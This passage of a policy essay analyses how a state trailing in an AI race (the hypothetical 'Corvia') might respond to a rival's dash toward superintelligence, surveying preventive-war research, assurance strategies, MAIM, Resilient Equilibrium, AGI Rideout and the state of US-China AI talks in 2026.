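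In RAND's terms, this would mean stopping at about level four, where a laboratory keeps out criminals but not a determined great power. However, AI is quickly making ordinary hackers more capable. If AI soon lets criminals do what only intelligence agencies can do now, a laboratory that left itself open to Corvia would be open to criminals too.

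## How the slower state can respond, and what both sides could agree

In the earlier examples, Arden plans its dash while Corvia mostly waits. A real government in Corvia's position would notice how exposed its saboteurs were, probably years before any dash, and respond. Its response, and any agreement it reached with Arden, could make a crisis calmer or much more dangerous.

### What the slower state can do alone

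If Corvia fears that Arden will wipe its servers just before a dash, its quickest remedy is to decide in advance to begin sabotage at the first sign of trouble. Nuclear planners call their version launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the warheads to land. The danger is a false alarm. If Corvia has a 2 per cent chance each month of mistaking something harmless, such as a large purchase of chips, for the start of a dash, it has about a 52 per cent chance of making that mistake at least once in three years. Knowing that Corvia will act on weak evidence also gives Arden a reason to disarm it, even if Arden never meant to dash.

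Corvia could also spread out its means of sabotage, which would take longer but be much calmer. It could divide its hackers into cells with separate servers, tools and targets. If Arden has an 80 per cent chance of finding any given cell before it attacks, at least one of four cells survives 59 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten survives 89 per cent of the time. This assumes that finding one cell doesn't help Arden find the next, which is hard to arrange if the same people trained them all. The cells would also need permission to act if headquarters went silent, which would make an unauthorised attack more likely. But a cell that expects to survive has no reason to use its access right away, and that weakens the fear of going second.

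Corvia can also prepare to recover faster. With a second team already trained, servers in storage and a stock of unused software flaws, it might cut its regeneration time from six months to two. Two months would match its detection and response time, so the window for a disarming attack in the dash model would close. This is probably Corvia's best option, because a reserve team threatens nobody unless Arden attacks.

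Holding access in reserve works less well as a deterrent, because Arden won't fear a route into its networks that it doesn't know about. Corvia could reveal routes it no longer needs. If it sent Arden's government data centre plans it had stolen two years earlier, Arden would have to wonder which other networks Corvia had entered. That might deter Arden from a dash, but it might also start the purge Corvia feared. Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that Corvia would then use its remaining access sooner.

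Arden can bury its data centres but not its ports, banks and power grid, so Corvia could threaten those instead. Even if Arden had removed every threat to the project, an even chance of Corvia causing losses of 250 elsewhere would give a dash worth 100 an expected value of −25, and Arden should hold back. But Corvia would have to be willing to carry out the threat against a rival that was about to become far stronger. Arden would also have to destroy many more of Corvia's forces before a dash, and any crisis would put civilians in danger from the start.

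A quieter response is for Corvia to steal Arden's models. If Corvia can copy them soon after Arden trains them, a dash gains Arden less. Suppose theft would halve the value of a successful dash, from 100 to 50. The longest dash Arden would try without attacking anyone then falls from 5.8 months to 4.4, and the highest chance of war it should accept for a six-month dash falls from 25 per cent to 14. Corvia would also have less reason to sabotage a project that it was copying. However, a stolen model does little for a state without the chips to run it widely, Arden could end the theft by purging its networks, and each copy increases the risk that a dangerous model leaks.

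Finally, Corvia could accept Arden's lead. This is the least confrontational choice, and it could make sense if Corvia trusts its nuclear weapons to keep it independent. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual, and think applying AI widely is as important as having the best model. A state with that view has little reason for sabotage, though Mazarr adds that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

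### Why preventive attacks are unlikely

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, even if nobody is about to attack it. War harms both sides, so they should usually prefer a bargain in which the rising state promises the declining one a decent share of what is at stake. But the rising state can break that promise once it is stronger. If the declining state expects to lose more than the rising state can concede now, it may prefer to fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 paper by Robert Powell as the standard account of how bargaining can fail for this reason even when neither side is misinformed.

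Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They set out the variables that push states towards preventive war, consider three scenarios in which those pressures could lead to one, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place them at the low end of published opinions, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

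An attack makes sense only if a government believes that AGI is close, that it would shift power greatly and for a long time, that an attack would delay AGI substantially, and that living with the rival's lead would be worse than the war that might follow. In the RAND version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash add that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

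They also find that preventive war is relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, while a state that already has AGI knows its value and can use it in the attack. This is bad news for Corvia, because it suggests that the stronger state may be the greater threat. A disarming attack falls between the two cases. Arden would strike before it had a monopoly, so it would also be acting on a forecast, and some of the doubts that restrain Corvia would restrain Arden too.

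Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the RAND paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He writes that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He thinks this gives people who advise governments a dilemma. They can tell officials how much powerful AI might change the world, and perhaps make an attack more likely, or they can say little and hope that it brings stability when it arrives. Clark argues that telling governments isn't certain to be the right choice, though most people would favor it.

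Exercises offer some evidence of how officials might behave. In RAND's Day After AGI series, a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the sessions that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive responses. That fits Clark's worry, although people in a half-day exercise risk nothing by choosing aggressive responses.

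RAND has since built a game called Breakwater around this problem. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game's designers want to know when competitors in the AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. They allow for attacks meant to secure a lead as well as those meant to stop the other side from reaching AGI first. Securing a lead is close to the purpose of a disarming attack, but the designers have in mind strikes on the rival's AI industry, not on its saboteurs. They call their findings from early plays initial observations and hypotheses, so it is too soon to treat Breakwater as evidence of what governments would do.

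### The attack on China that the United States didn't make

American leaders faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when they saw that China was building an atomic bomb. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Officials considered air strikes, covert sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan. In July 1963 President Kennedy, alarmed by the Chinese programme, had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

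Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against a strike. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to have little effect on the balance of power in Asia, because the United States would remain vastly stronger and China would have good reason not to provoke it. Bombers might miss plants that American intelligence hadn't found, and China could rebuild what they hit. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and on 16 October China tested its first bomb. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. An attack based on their beliefs about the programme might well have hit the wrong places.

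Five years later, during clashes on its border with China, the Soviet Union considered a strike of its own. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react. The Soviet Union held back as well.

This is encouraging, since China couldn't hit the United States with nuclear weapons in 1964, and the Americans still didn't attack. But not all of Robert Johnson's arguments carry over to AI. The problem of unknown targets would remain, and would probably be worse for Arden, because hackers are easier to hide than uranium plants. His point about rebuilding matters less. The United States wanted to stop China's programme for good, so a delay of a few years didn't seem worth a war, whereas Arden would need a delay of only a few months. Johnson also thought that the Chinese bomb would change little, while a government considering a dash to superintelligence would expect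 superintelligence to change a great deal.

### The fear of being trampled

Patell, of the research institute GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine a strategy of restraint for the United States. Its rivals might worry that it would use a decisive strategic advantage to "trample" them, meaning end their existence as independent countries. Governments that feared this might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Under restraint, the United States would try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't trample them even if it could. Patell and Guest think this would serve American interests, because a preventive war would be very damaging even if the United States won.

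Their case depends on what the rival is unsure about. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use one to trample anybody. Suppose Corvia gives each of these claims a 60 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. Corvia then puts its chance of being trampled at about 22 per cent. Suppose also that Corvia would lose 100 if trampled and 15 by attacking Arden's project, and that an attack would prevent trampling four times out of five. Attacking is the better choice if the chance of being trampled is above about 19 per cent, so Corvia attacks. If Arden's assurances lower the last belief from 60 per cent to 50, the chance of being trampled falls to 18 per cent and Corvia waits. But if Corvia were already certain of the first two claims, Arden would have to bring the last belief below about 19 per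 cent, which would take far stronger assurances.

Assurances can also be temporary. If Corvia expects to catch up in five years, it needs to feel safe only until then.

Such promises are hard to make believable. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that would hurt the United States today might be trivial to a country that AI had made immensely rich and strong. They also describe a type shift problem, which arises because governments change. If each new government in Arden had a 10 per cent chance of trampling Corvia, there would be about a 27 per cent chance that at least one of the next three would do so.

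Because of these problems, some familiar ways of signalling good intentions don't work. A government can often show that it means what it says by accepting a loss up front. But an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would accept the loss just as readily and then overpower its rival anyway. Public promises work a little better, since breaking them damages a country's reputation. However, American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and international pressure might no longer have much effect.

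Patell and Guest find more promise in costs that the leader recovers only if it keeps its commitments. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips. More ambitiously, the United States could build AI systems that refuse to help trample anyone. Nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable, and a rival would also need to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without the restriction.

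Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures that the United States could adopt now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could also take more control over first strikes, which they define as any pre-emptive attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. That definition covers a disarming attack on saboteurs.

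Such an attack could easily escape a legislature's oversight. A 2014 bill would have made presidents consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations involving members of the armed forces that last, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. Arden's weekend raid on Corvia's servers wouldn't count. The United States might also carry out such a raid as a covert action, and in extraordinary circumstances American law lets the president report a covert action to just eight members of Congress. Closing these gaps would give a rival some evidence of restraint that it could check by reading the new law.

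Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. That is fair, but assurances work against sabotage deterrence. If Corvia believes Arden's promises, it has less reason to sabotage the project, and Arden can race ahead without interference. Assurances could therefore prevent a war without slowing the race. They also fail if Arden disarms Corvia first, since few things would do more to convince Corvia that it was about to be overpowered.

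### What an agreement would change for the leader

An agreement could change the quantities in the dash model, most obviously breakout time, which is how long a dash takes. The two states could lengthen it by capping their AI chips or moving some of them to other countries. If a dash took more than about ten months, it wouldn't be worthwhile for Arden even after a perfect disarming attack. But a small extension could do harm, because Arden would accept a higher risk of war to disarm Corvia before a six-month dash than before a four-month one.

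Keeping chips abroad, as Patell and Guest propose, would be one way to make the extension large enough. Suppose Arden kept half its research chips in a third country, which seized them on the day the dash began. Under Gan's assumption about how research speed depends on compute, a dash that would otherwise take seven months would take about 9.9. Inspectors could check most of this by counting chips and large data centres, but they couldn't count improvements in algorithms, which would shorten the breakout time again even if no chips moved.

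Earlier detection deters an ordinary dash, but it also makes removing Corvia's forces first more valuable to Arden, unless Corvia learns to rebuild faster as well. If Corvia could notice a dash and respond in one month instead of two, the longest dash Arden would try without attacking would fall from 5.8 months to 4.8. The longest dash it would try after a successful disarming attack would stay the same, because Corvia would still have to rebuild. The window for a disarming attack would therefore grow from four months to five. Better monitoring would also make Corvia less likely to act on a false alarm. Each side could check its own monitoring by comparing what it had seen with what the other side later announced.

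The two states could also promise not to attack each other's monitoring and command systems, including early-warning satellites and the networks that carry nuclear orders. The ABM Treaty had a related rule that forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. If Arden kept such a promise, Corvia would be less likely to mistake a raid on its hackers for the start of a nuclear attack. But that would also make the raid safer for Arden, and a disarming attack that carries a 5 per cent chance of war is more tempting than one that carries 30 per cent. Corvia would gain most if the promise also covered the systems with which it watches Arden's AI project, since Arden couldn't then blind Corvia before the dash.

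Checking a promise like this in advance is nearly impossible. Arden's hackers might enter Corvia's command network only to spy, but the same access would let them shut it down. If Arden destroyed a satellite, Corvia would know at once that the promise had been broken, but by then the crisis would have begun.

Limits on hardening would keep Arden's project vulnerable to sabotage, much as the ABM Treaty kept cities vulnerable to missiles. In the dash model, strong hardening helped Arden more than a perfect disarming attack did. A limit on how deep a state could bury its data centres would be fairly easy to check, because the digging is visible by satellite, but a limit on laboratory security would be harder to check. Limits on hardening also wouldn't stop Arden from disarming Corvia, and might make that look like the only way left to protect its project.

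Inspections of data centres, which MAIM's proponents recommend, would support most of these measures. To rule out a dangerous secret project, Patell and Guest think a rival would need to be confident about the AI systems it knew of and confident that there were no others. The first is difficult because a laboratory can easily remove a model's restrictions after an inspection. The second might require tracking large amounts of compute across the country. Inspectors would also learn where the cooling plants and cables were, which would help Corvia plan sabotage, so Arden might refuse inspections even if it were not planning a dash.

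Inspections could also make a disarming attack less attractive, because a leader that relied on them would risk losing them by attacking. Iran shut most inspectors out after Israel and the United States bombed it. If Corvia did the same, Arden would no longer be able to monitor Corvia's AI projects when Corvia had the most reason to rush.

### Managed vulnerability, resilience and riding it out

Strategists disagree about which of these measures to build a policy on, mostly because they disagree about what would make the transition dangerous. MAIM's proponents want both sides to remain vulnerable. They don't expect states to trust each other, and their plan doesn't require them to, because a state that can see its rival's project and could stop it has less to fear if the rival lies.

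Mazarr thinks this gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He argues that mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas under MAIM each side would constantly threaten one. He also doubts the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. He and his RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

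He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The two countries would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and would use new AI capabilities with restraint. Each would invest in intelligence about the other's progress and keep its own AI from falling decisively behind. Above all, each would make its society and AI industry able to absorb attacks and accidents, and keep enough ability to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

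Mazarr doesn't expect promises alone to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. His plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so a state that falls behind in one field has time to recover. If it arrived quickly, a slower state that had given up sabotage could stop the leader only by threatening to retaliate.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and draw inspiration from what steadied the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. Their aim is for the country to come through the transition safely however it unfolds, even if a rival pulls ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

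In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller criticised the belief that one state will inevitably dominate the world after crossing some AGI threshold, because states that believe this neglect the dangers along the way. Frelinger added that countries become unpredictable when they act on expectations about the future, and that they create some of their own fears about AGI. If a rival's lead is survivable, losing the race isn't a reason to start a war.

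| Strategy | The slower state's means of sabotage | Protection of AI projects | What happens if the leader disarms its rival first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Stability depends on them | States should avoid drastic hardening | The deterrent fails until the slower state rebuilds |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Both sides promise not to use them against AI projects | Hide, disperse, defend and harden | The slower state must rely on retaliation by other means |
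| AGI Rideout | Stability doesn't depend on them | Make the AI industry more resilient | The slower state must be able to withstand the leader's new capabilities |
| Restraint (Patell and Guest) | Less reason to use them if assurances work | Not the focus, though some chips could go abroad | The leader's assurances lose most of their value |

The effect of resilience depends on who adopts it. If Arden and Corvia both protected their AI projects and their societies, neither would gain much by striking first. If only Arden did so, its programme would look to Corvia much like hardening before a dash, even if Arden's planners were sincere. The RAND strategies address the United States, which is ahead. To work as intended, they would have to leave China feeling at least as safe as before, which American resilience alone wouldn't do. Washington might have to welcome Chinese efforts to protect AI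 projects that the United States would rather be able to disrupt.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) presents this as a modest agreement that later talks about mutual restraint could build on, since neither country can manage the misuse of AGI alone. The agreement doesn't forbid attacks on the systems that carry nuclear orders, so it would do little to calm Corvia's generals if those systems failed.

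After Xi met President Trump in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government said the two had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Trump confirmed they had discussed guardrails, but the White House didn't confirm a dialogue, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. By mid-September neither government wanted to slow AI development. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy". Xi had warned in June of a "loss of control" over the technology, but his government rejected calls for a slower pace. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS that Beijing saw such calls as an American effort to secure technological dominance.

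That suspicion had some basis. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for the industry to pace its progress, but he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. A slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage does not reassure the state that is behind. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI.

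Analysts in both countries still see room for agreement on narrower matters. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, published an argument that AI safety belongs on the agenda of high-level meetings because some of the worst risks cross borders. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS that a grand agreement might be the wrong approach with China. She suggested sharing cybersecurity practices, keeping AI from terrorists and opening low-level technical talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that each country make its own AI safer in its own interest, whatever the other does. That would need no verification, but it wouldn't restrain a state from racing ahead either.

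Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 24 September. The next day the United States announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

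The incident channel could be useful in the first hours of a crisis, when Corvia has to decide whether a failed network is an accident, a raid or the beginning of a war. A National Interest analysis, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarised, describes an AI-assisted intelligence report that wrongly claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials discovered the mistake. A channel helps with errors like that one, but much less when the leading state is lying about a real attack.

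Neither the channel nor the dialogue, as the governments announced them, limits hardening, opens a data centre to inspection or puts any system off limits to attack. Scholars disagree about how much there is to negotiate. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore describes the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if they held back but each speeds up because it fears the other. On 17 November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued instead, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If Capri is right, neither government can safely rely on promises it can't check. By December 2026 the two governments had announced no way to check any.
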